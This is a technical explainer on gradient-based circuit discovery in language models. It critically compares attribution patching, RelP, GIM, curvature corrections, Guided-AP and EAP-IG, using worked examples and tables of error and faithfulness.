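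It is not obvious why RelP works so well. For a GELU input of 1, it uses a coefficient of 0.841 instead of the gradient, which is 1.083. The coefficient is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point on the GELU curve, so it is exact if the patch moves the input to zero. RelP doesn't solve saturation. For the neuron whose input rises from −3 to 1, it predicts a change of 0.005, which has the right sign but is over 150 times too small.

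The GELU rule may matter more than the normalisation rule in the GPT-2 models. RelP changes both at once, but removing layer normalisation did not noticeably improve attribution patching in GPT-2 small. But the models without layer normalisation had been fine-tuned, and the tests used different measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A later study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), gives some independent support for RelP. It uses RelP to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B and compares the ranking with one from integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method changes one neuron's value in eight steps while everything else stays as in the base run, so its results should be close to the true patching effect. The two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings, though this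 is weaker evidence because RelP had helped select the candidates. The study credits its use of RelP partly to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

### What relevance gives up

Attribution patching becomes more accurate as the patch gets smaller, because the gradient is the true slope at the starting point. RelP has no such guarantee. If a GELU input rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.109. The gradient predicts 0.108 and RelP predicts 0.084. A smaller patch would leave RelP's percentage error almost unchanged. RelP also requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each architecture, which Jafari and colleagues list as a limitation.

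LRP scores can even depend on how a calculation is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of 2, 3 and 4 as an example. Leave-one-out, which works like occlusion, gives each number a score of 24, because setting any of them to zero lowers the product from 24 to zero. A common LRP rule splits the score equally between the two sides of each multiplication, so the numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4).

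You et al. saw the same thing in a small image classifier with attention but no softmax, where they could change the order of multiplication without changing the output. The LRP scores from the two orders correlated at 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out. RelP splits products this way in the Qwen2 and Gemma models, but not in GPT-2 or Pythia, which have no gated MLPs.

For attention, the question is instead whether to propagate anything through the softmax. You et al. compared two versions of LRP on BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews. AttnLRP passes relevance back through both the attention weights and the values. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the values. On short reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On long reviews, the correlations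 were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers.

These experiments scored input words rather than internal components, and they didn't test RelP itself. The result also doesn't mean that constant attention weights are good for finding circuits, because they would give a score of zero to any component that only affects where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, the heads that suppress the repeated name work largely by changing the name movers' queries, so constant weights would hide much of their effect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses constant weights, but its results agree with those from integrated gradients, which suggests that the neurons of interest there act mainly through the values.

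### When attention compensates for a change

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identify another way for the softmax to hide a component. Their starting point is the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention score of token j:

∂M/∂aⱼ = Aⱼ Σₖ Aₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here aⱼ is the score before the softmax, Aⱼ is the attention weight after it, and gⱼ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The sum runs over the other tokens k. The gradient with respect to aⱼ is small if all the other weights are near zero, which is ordinary saturation. It is also small if the tokens that receive substantial weight all contribute the same thing, because then gⱼ − gₖ is near zero for each of them.

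Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output, 0.98. Removing the first token's score shifts its weight mostly to the second token, which carries the same information, so the output falls only to 0.96. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Removing both scores makes the output zero. Patching either score alone has a tiny effect, and attribution patching correctly estimates this from the gradient, but these individual effects don't measure how much the two tokens matter together.

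Edin and colleagues' method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), is therefore designed to capture the joint effect. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which makes the attention weights more even. In the example, they become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. Because the third token's contribution differs from those of the first two, giving it more weight keeps the gradient from vanishing. The expression above rises from 0.0098 to 0.042, although an exact derivative at temperature 2 would also halve the result.

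To test whether self-repair occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues looked at the 1% of attention weights estimated to be most important and picked out cases where the tokens with substantial weight had nearly equal gradients. They found 65 to 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the two largest scores together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, and GIM's gradient came closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient did. This gap was expected, because they chose cases that met the condition under which the algebra predicts it. The counts are more informative, but they depend on the cut-offs.

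In exchange, GIM gives up the individual patching effect. Edin and colleagues say that the joint effect is the right target if a change would alter several attention scores at once, and that otherwise the individual effect is. GIM always assumes that all of the interacting scores change, which they describe as naive. It also cannot determine which later attention scores a change in an early layer would affect.

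The method also treats the normalising factor in layer normalisation as a constant, as RelP does, and divides the gradient by 2 wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. Such products occur between queries and keys, between attention weights and values, and in gated MLPs. Edin and colleagues justify the division with the example of a query of 4X and a key of 5X, whose product is 20X². If X falls from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives a predicted fall of 360, twice the actual fall.

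But patching rarely sets a value to zero. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, the gradient predicts 120, and the halved gradient predicts 60. In this example, halving improves the estimate only if X loses more than half its value. Edin and colleagues point out another weakness. A single component may affect the query much more than the key, which leaves attribution patching little or nothing to double-count, so dividing by 2 makes the estimate too small. Halving is also the rule that gave different scores to the same product of three numbers.

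GIM still found better circuits than other gradient methods on one of the two main measures in the MIB benchmark. This measure divides a circuit's performance by the full model's and averages over circuits of different sizes. GIM's average across models and tasks was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. Scores above 1 mean a circuit outperformed the full model, which can happen when it leaves out components that work against the right answer. On the other measure, which is based on how closely circuits match the full model's behavior, GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG.

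GIM's performance may depend little on raising the softmax temperature. Edin and colleagues removed one modification at a time in a related task, in which they scored input words by importance and measured how much the prediction changed when they deleted the important ones. GIM scored 0.59 on yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2-2B. The score fell to 0.53 without the higher temperature, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation, and 0.09 without the halving. Removing the higher temperature changed the score by more than 0.05 in only four of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

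## Can the error be predicted and corrected from curvature?

The fixes for attention and activation functions each correct the error from one kind of operation. A more general approach is to measure the metric's curvature in the direction of the patch, whatever its cause, and add the missing quadratic term, ½δᵀHδ, to the estimate. Zhang and Wang used this approach to correct attribution patching and to develop a score for detecting unreliable estimates.

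### Getting the curvature from a second backward pass

A head's output in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so its Hessian H has about 590,000. The correction needs only the number δᵀHδ, and computing it doesn't require building H. Attribution patching already calculates ∇M · δ. If the software records that calculation, a second backward pass can differentiate ∇M · δ with respect to the component's value, with δ held fixed. This gives the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and its dot product with δ is δᵀHδ.

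For the neuron whose value rises by 0.4, the gradient is 5 and the second derivative is −5. The estimate is 5 × 0.4 = 2, and its derivative is −5 × 0.4 = −2. Multiplying this derivative by 0.4 and halving the result gives −0.4, the quadratic term missing from the estimate.

The second backward pass takes longer than the first because it goes back through the gradient calculation as well as the forward pass. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang timed attribution patching at 0.8 seconds per prompt and the corrected version at 2.2 seconds. The ratio depends on the software. In a benchmark from ICLR Blogposts, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX, but four to five times as long in PyTorch for two transformers.

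The reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the size of the estimate:

|δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

For the neuron above, the score is 0.4/2 = 0.2. A score near 1 means the quadratic term is about as large as the estimate, so it could double the estimate or cancel it.

### Smaller steps for large patches

A quadratic correction can overshoot if the curvature changes along the way. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and HVP at the start of each. The error of one full-length step is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. The bound for each of the K shorter steps is K³ times smaller, so their total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Five steps reduce the bound by a factor of 25.

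The attention weight σ(z) shows what each version can and can't do. All three patches below change the score z by 8.

| Change in z | True effect | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.92 | 4.0 |
| 1 to −7 | −0.73 | −1.57 | −4.48 | −0.77 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0 |

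The score correctly flags the first two patches, but one step barely improves the estimate for the first and makes the estimate for the second much worse. For the third patch, the sigmoid has no curvature at the starting point, so the score is zero even though the estimate is four times too large. With five steps, the estimate is within about 6% of the true effect for all three patches.

The limit on the error assumes that the Hessian changes along the segment at a rate of at most L₃. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ for attention heads from HVPs at the start, middle and end of each segment. The resulting limit was at least as large as the error left after one-step correction for 82% of 2,877 combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 small, and for 95% of 4,152 in Gemma-2-2B.

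The other cases don't show that the assumption is false. Softmax and GELU are smooth, and so is layer normalisation unless its input has almost no variance, so some finite L₃ nearly always exists. Three points can only give a lower estimate of it. In GPT-2 small, the failures were concentrated in layer 0, where the typical L₃ was more than 30 times that of the middle layers. Nanda, as well as Syed and colleagues, also had trouble with patches near the embeddings. However, using the check as a guarantee saves no computation over patching, because computing an HVP at the end of the segment requires running the model with the patch in place, which already gives the exact effect.

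### Can one product correct every component?

One HVP gives the curvature for one head, so correcting 1,024 heads separately takes 1,024 HVPs. Zhang and Wang instead describe a joint calculation that uses the changes in all the components at once and then splits the result among them. With this method, the correction can require only about one extra backward pass per prompt.

The joint calculation also includes interactions, which are not part of a single component's patching effect. For the product ab, with both components going from 0 to 1, attribution patching correctly assigns an effect of 0 to a. The joint HVP is (1, 1), so the correction adds ½ × 1 × 1 = ½, and the resulting score matches the joint IG score but is wrong as an estimate of the patching effect.

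Interactions can be strong in real models. Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with the combined strength of its interactions in Qwen3-8B on the IOI task. For the median head, the interactions were 5.8 times as strong as its own curvature among 32 heads, and 77 times as strong among all 1,152. They reduce the problem by giving each component's change a random sign and averaging over many draws. For ab, equal signs give 1 and opposite signs give −1, so the average is 0, the correct curvature for a alone. But the averages are noisy, and the noise grows with the strength of the interactions.

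The correction was therefore probably never both fast and exact. Zhang and Wang report scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 5.8 seconds, which is plausible only if the edges were scored jointly. Their circuit results, however, use a separate Hessian-vector product for each edge.

### Does the error come from downstream?

Zhang and Wang's main conclusion is that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They conclude this because the curvature of the whole network differs greatly from the curvature of a neuron's activation function and is almost uncorrelated with it.

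For an attention head's output, the conclusion has to be true. Nothing nonlinear happens at the head after the patch, so any curvature must come from later parts of the model. For an MLP neuron patched before its activation function f, the chain rule gives two sources of curvature:

M″(z) = (slope of M with respect to the neuron's output) × f″(z) + (curvature of M with respect to that output) × f′(z)²

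The first term comes from the activation function and the second from the network after it. The comparison uses f″(z) alone, without multiplying it by the downstream slope. That slope varies greatly between neurons and can have either sign, so f″(z) could correlate poorly with the total even if the second term were zero. The local correction ½f″(z)δ², which gave errors above 750%, also leaves out the downstream slope.

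Other measurements in the same paper suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. When neurons were scored before the activation function, attribution patching had a median error of 35% in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. Scoring them after it reduced the median to 4% and 6% respectively, although the rest of the network downstream was the same. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only the final normalisation and a matrix multiplication follow the MLP, scoring before the activation function still gave an error of 33% for a raw logit. Scoring neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, removes most of this error without any HVP.

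### How large are the errors?

The main comparison covers attention heads in six models on IOI, greater-than and factual recall. For IOI, Zhang and Wang swapped names as usual. For the other two tasks, they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one, so the clean and corrupted prompts are less carefully matched. The metric was the log probability of the correct token. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

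| Task and model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
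| Greater-than, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Greater-than, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
| Factual, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Factual, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |
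| Factual, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

Attribution patching's errors range from 7.4% to 68.7%. The lowest figure, for Gemma on the greater-than task, is hard to interpret. The task treats two-digit numbers as single tokens, but Zhang and Wang note that Gemma's tokenizer splits them. The next lowest error is 14.8%.

One-step correction reduced the error in every row except IOI in Pythia-410M. Excluding that row and the doubtful Gemma row, the reductions range from 4% for factual recall in Pythia-410M to 62% for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the text, Zhang and Wang report a higher range for heads, 72% to 90%. Those figures are for the typical head, where attribution patching was already accurate, with median errors of 4% to 7%. The heads that matter most for a circuit have much larger errors and improve less. In Pythia-410M, the median error on factual prompts was 4% over all heads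 and 69% for the top five.

The correction also works on corruptions other than random tokens. When Zhang and Wang replaced "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" and made similar swaps, one-step correction reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

GIM did worse than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where both were tested. This is weaker evidence against GIM than it seems, because GIM estimates what happens when several attention scores change together, while the table reports the effect of patching one head. In a separate comparison over all heads on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM's error was 2.6% and attribution patching's was 4.4%. AtP\*'s error in the same comparison was 2.9%, but Zhang and Wang used their own reimplementation, and they describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues, who drop one layer's gradient at a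 time.

### Why does so much error remain?

On IOI in Pythia-410M, one-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to overshooting, as in the patch from 1 to −7, and five steps did reduce the error to 18.0%. If the error had fallen in proportion to 1/K², five steps would have reduced it from 47.5% to about 2%. Using more than five steps helped little.

This remaining error is puzzling because, by completeness, IG along a single head's segment should give that head's patching effect. With ten points, the remaining errors were even larger on factual recall than on this task, from 32% to 64%.

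IG and five-step correction had errors within 0.8 percentage points of each other on seven of the nine tasks where both were run. For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the errors were 40.6% and 40.7%. This suggests that large errors are probably not caused by using too few points to capture a jump in the metric along the segment. The two methods sample the segment in different ways, so a narrow jump should usually give them different errors.

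Two numerical methods that agree this closely have probably converged on the same quantity. The remaining gap probably exists because that quantity differs slightly from the one the patching runs measured. For example, Zhang and Wang's introduction describes inserting clean values into the corrupted run, while their appendix describes the opposite for IG. If the true effects and the estimates used different base runs, no number of steps would close the gap. Moving several heads at once would have the same effect, because the scores would then include interactions between them.

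In Pythia-410M, replacing one gradient with ten lowered the error on factual recall only from 68.7% to 63.9%, which suggests that curvature along the segment accounts for a small part of that error. The table therefore doesn't show that factual recall is too curved for any method to handle. The IOI results in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B are better evidence about curvature, because both multi-point methods reduce the error to about 3%.

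The gap also weakens a claim about efficiency. Zhang and Wang report that, on IOI in Pythia-410M, five-step correction used 3.5 times less computation than IG at 35 points and had a lower error (18.0% against 18.5%). But IG at ten points had a lower error than either.

### A head that the gradient ranks too low

Curvature can make attribution patching underestimate an important head, as it does for head 4.11 (L4H11) of GPT-2 small. The head's patching effect on the IOI task is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, which ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, so a researcher using the score would have known to check this head.

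The correction recovers less than half of this head's missing effect, but that is enough to include it in a circuit of the top 26 heads, which it would just miss with uncorrected attribution patching scores. Across all 144 heads, the correction hardly changes the ranking. The Kendall correlation with the true ranking, which compares the order of every pair of heads, is 0.568 before correction and 0.567 after.

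Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head and attribute its error to an interaction between the detection of repeated names and the swapped name. But Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous-token head, which copies information about each token to the one after it. If it is a previous-token head, Zhang and Wang's explanation is in doubt, though the measured scores are unaffected.

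On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 70% of the true top five heads on average, and five-step correction found 83%. In Pythia-410M, one-step correction found 80%, up from 76%.

The MIB benchmark tests whole circuits instead of lists of heads. Circuits chosen with five-step correction scored better on both of its measures than those chosen with EAP or EAP-IG in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG did much better than five-step correction on the performance measure (3.29 against 2.15). One-step correction also reduced the error for sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2 small by 81% to 86%. Attribution patching was already very accurate there, correlating with patching at 0.9996 or higher.

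### How useful is the warning?

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error was over 50%. At their suggested threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. It flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad.

In a set of 1,000 components, that means 400 flags, of which 144 are correct and 256 are false alarms. About 18 bad estimates go unflagged. An unflagged component therefore has about a 3% chance of being badly estimated, compared with 16% for a component chosen at random. This makes the score more useful for identifying good estimates than bad ones. It separated the two much better without the quarter of components that had the smallest effects, which is reassuring because few circuits depend on those components.

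The share of flagged components is hard to predict. In another analysis of Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, compared with 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Anyone using the score on a new model or type of component should also patch some low-scoring components, especially because the score is zero whenever the curve is straight at its starting point, even if it bends later.

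The proposed workflow is to compute the score for every component and correct only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang report that this gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute. But computing the score already requires δᵀHδ, and the one-step correction then takes only an addition, so skipping it saves almost no compute. The flags are more useful for choosing which components to actually patch.

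### Learning the error from a few real patches

Zhang and colleagues' Guided-AP corrects the estimates for unpatched neurons by the median error of a patched sample, without computing curvature on the prompts being analysed. In each MLP layer, it divides the neurons into eight groups by the size of their attribution patching estimates and patches eight neurons chosen at random from each group. It uses another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

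They compared this with curvature corrections on IOI prompts in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The HVP and IG methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Error here is the total absolute error as a share of the total absolute effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
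| One-step HVP | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step HVP | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| IG, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Real patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336. A patch needs only a forward pass, and many patches can run in one batch. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 patches. These timings weaken the main argument for curvature corrections in large models. Zhang and Wang call the HVP the only feasible second-order correction at 8 billion parameters or more, because IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But they had already patched the heads of those models to get the true effects for their table.

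IG had the same error with four points as with eight, to three decimal places. This is expected on the smooth path of a single component, so the large errors that IG left on attention heads look even more likely to come from a mismatch between calculations. Almost all of the remaining error here came from the neurons that the HVP and IG methods hadn't corrected.

Guided-AP does better because it also changes the estimates for those neurons. This works only if the sample represents ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. The gains are also small in absolute terms, since uncorrected attribution patching was off by only about 1.5%.

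The version that learns each head's average error from some prompts and applies it to others worked well on factual recall, but on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that biased sampling was the cause, because they had patched heads mostly on prompts where the estimates were large. If a head's error is 0.3 on those prompts and −0.1 on most others, a correction learned from the first group can shift the average estimate in the wrong direction.

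A curvature-based alternative avoided this failure. It estimated each head's average curvature from the random-sign HVPs and slightly reduced the error on the same task. On factual recall, it removed 46% of the error, while the correction learned from real patches removed at least 75%.

Learning a correction also takes computing time. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the correction learned from real patches helps, it recovers that time after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, spending the same time patching the components with the largest estimates gave more accurate averages in every setting they tested.

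## When does integrating gradients change the circuit that is found?

Integrating gradients along each component's own patch segment gives the patching effect, but it takes longer than patching. EAP-IG is much faster because it uses one path for the whole model. It averages gradients over a few runs on inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts, and it uses the same runs to score every edge. It often finds better circuits than EAP, although its scores would not equal the patching effects even with infinitely many runs.

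### One path for every edge

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The method first runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts to get every component's output on each. It then moves the corrupted prompt's token embeddings towards the clean ones in steps. With five steps, the embeddings are moved by fractions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 of the distance.

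The model runs on each blend, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss at every component's input. The loss is the metric with its sign reversed. For the edge from u to v, the score is

(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (average gradient at v's input)

EAP with integrated gradients differs from EAP only in the gradient it uses. The last blend of the corrupted and clean prompts is the clean prompt itself, so with one step the formula reduces to EAP. Five steps take about five times as long as EAP, regardless of how many edges the model has.

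If two IOI prompts differ only in the giver's name, interpolating between their input embeddings changes only that name's embedding. At the halfway point, that embedding is the average of the two names' embeddings, which did not occur in training. As it changes, all the later activations that depend on it change together.

### Why more steps do not lead to the patching effect

The embeddings move in straight lines at constant speed, but the values inside the model don't. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a component computes u = x², and the metric is u². Patching u from 0 to 1 raises the metric by 1. The gradient with respect to u is 2u, or 2x², which averages 2/3 over the path. Since u changes by 1, the EAP-IG score approaches 2/3 instead of 1 as the number of steps grows.

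The example has only one component, so the error comes from that component's uneven movement along the path, not from interactions. The component stays near zero, where the slope is small, for much of the path and passes quickly through the steep part. An exact path integral would multiply each gradient by the distance the component moves at that point. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total distance, which is correct only if the component's speed is uncorrelated with the gradient. The completeness guarantee of ordinary integrated gradients therefore applies to the embeddings but not to these scores. If internal values jump as sharply as the outputs that Janiak and colleagues measured, a few evenly spaced blends could miss most of the steep part.

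Interactions between components add a second error. Suppose the output is the product ab, and both components go from 0 to 1. Each component's score approaches ½ as the number of steps grows, but raising one component alone from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0 if the other is at 0 and by 1 if the other is at 1.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks:

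| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | John gives a bottle of milk to Mary | A third name replaces the second "John" | Logit difference |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | "man" replaces "nurse" | Logit difference |
| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" | Another capital | Logit difference |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | The start year ends in 01 | Probability difference |
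| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "key" replaces "keys" | Probability difference |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | An item from another category, such as cars | Probability difference |

They built each circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. They then removed any component left without inputs or outputs. To test the circuit, they ran the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit set to its value from the corrupted prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model does on clean prompts, and 0 means it performs only as well as the full model does on corrupted ones.

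EAP-IG's faithfulness was about 0.1 higher than EAP's for small circuits on greater-than, and at least 0.2 higher at every size on capital–country. The largest gaps were on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, and on hypernymy, where EAP's circuit recovered only half of the model's performance at 2,000 edges. The two methods did about equally well on gender bias and IOI.

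*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reran the comparison and added a method of the same name, which uses a different path. The table shows some of the paper's results for GPT-2 small, as percent faithfulness for EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP. The three circuit sizes are 1%, 1.6% and 2.5% of the model's 32,491 edges.

| Task | About 325 edges | About 520 edges | About 812 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
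| IOI | 0 / 43 / 41 | 53 / 50 / 60 | 57 / 62 / 80 |
| Gender bias | 80 / 74 / 79 | 80 / 89 / 90 | 90 / 91 / 91 |
| Capital–country | 13 / 75 / 83 | 30 / 86 / 92 | 61 / 92 / 94 |
| Greater-than | 93 / 95 / 95 | 95 / 98 / 99 | 96 / 99 / 99 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0 / 14 / 37 | 34 / 72 / 83 | 76 / 85 / 96 |
| Hypernymy | 10 / 17 / 24 | 30 / 39 / 46 | 46 / 56 / 67 |

If the gradients were the same at every blend, EAP and EAP-IG would give identical scores and circuits. A large gap in faithfulness therefore shows that some important gradients change between the two prompts. Subject–verb agreement looks like a case of saturation. EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and without this edge many of the heads it chose had no inputs. At 100 and 200 edges, removing these heads left no edges in the circuit. EAP-IG scored the edge high, as expected if its gradient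 is small on the clean prompt and larger at blends between the two prompts.

Since so much depended on one edge, the size of the gap doesn't measure how nonlinear the model is overall. The failure also seems to depend on the model. In GPT-2 XL, with 0.8% of the edges, faithfulness on subject–verb agreement was 90% for EAP and 94% for EAP-IG. On capital–country, the gap in that model was still large, with 44% for EAP and 75% for EAP-IG.

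The metric probably causes some of the curvature, since probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. But it can't be the only cause, because greater-than uses a probability difference and shows almost no gap, while capital–country uses a logit difference and shows a large one.

The small gap on greater-than is consistent with a nearly linear response but doesn't prove it. Zhang and Wang measured an average attribution patching error of 44% for the five most important heads in GPT-2 small on a greater-than task, though they used random-token corruption and a different metric. Errors of this size can leave the circuit unchanged if the right edges still rank high enough.

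IOI shows more clearly that similar results from EAP and EAP-IG don't imply linearity. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by activation patching quickly passed 0.8, so neither gradient method ranked the edges as usefully as patching did. Patching had this advantage only when it used the logit difference, not the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

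Where EAP-IG helps, it seems to do so by ranking the few most important edges better. EAP's overall ranking was closer to the ranking from patching, but EAP-IG's top edges overlapped more with the top edges from patching when the lists compared had up to about 50 edges.

### How many steps, and where?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for integrated gradients, but Hanna and colleagues found that three would be enough for EAP-IG. They tried 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. With two steps, the greater-than circuit was unfaithful and the IOI results resembled EAP's. With three or more, faithfulness was high and changed little. They chose five to leave a margin.

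EAP-IG may do poorly with two steps because it takes each step's gradient at the end nearer the clean prompt. This pulls the average towards the gradient at the clean prompt, which is the one EAP uses. For example, suppose a gradient rises linearly from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one, so its true average is 0.5. With two steps, EAP-IG averages gradients of 0.5 and 1 and gets 0.75. With five steps, it gets 0.6.

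Taking each gradient at the middle of its step would give exactly 0.5 here, even with one step. If the gradient changes smoothly, the error falls as 1/T for the endpoint rule and 1/T² for the midpoint rule, where T is the number of steps. For a gradient that rises as the square of the distance, going from five steps to ten cuts the endpoint error from 0.107 to 0.052 and the midpoint error from 0.0033 to 0.0008. The midpoint rule needs no extra runs, but it can still miss a jump narrower than the gap between points.

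Another way to remove the bias is to average the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, which also gives 0.5 in the example. Hanna and colleagues tested this as a baseline, and EAP-IG with five steps beat it only on subject–verb agreement. This suggests that few important edges have near-zero gradients at both ends, since the baseline would miss those. Zhang, Dong and colleagues did find one such edge in the IOI task, with a gradient that was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and clearly nonzero only in between.

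Using more integration steps brings EAP-IG's estimate closer to its own limit, which isn't the patching effect. This may be why extra steps did not help in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), which looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. On MMLU astronomy questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's edges, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen ones, and more steps didn't change this. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the combined effects of edges, and adding steps removes neither problem.

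### Using KL divergence

Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can use KL divergence as its metric, because the gradient of KL divergence is zero only at the clean blend. KL divergence is useful because it works for any task and doesn't need a list of right and wrong answers.

With KL divergence as the metric, the integrated scores depend mostly on gradients nearer the corrupted prompt, whereas EAP uses only the gradient at the clean prompt. Near the clean prompt, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, so its gradient grows roughly in proportion to that distance. The gradient is therefore zero at the clean prompt and small at the blend closest to it.

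On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, which neither version of activation patching did. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because a high faithfulness score doesn't rule out that the circuit reached full performance by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

### Other paths between the prompts

Integration can follow other paths through the model. The table compares them for scoring components, with m points on each path.

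| What the method interpolates | What changes together | Runs needed | Result with many points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings (EAP-IG) | Everything that depends on the changed tokens | m | Not the patching effect in general |
| Activations, one layer at a time | All components in that layer, and what follows | m × number of layers | The patching effect, if components within the layer do not interact |
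| One component's activation | That component, and what follows | m × number of components | The patching effect |

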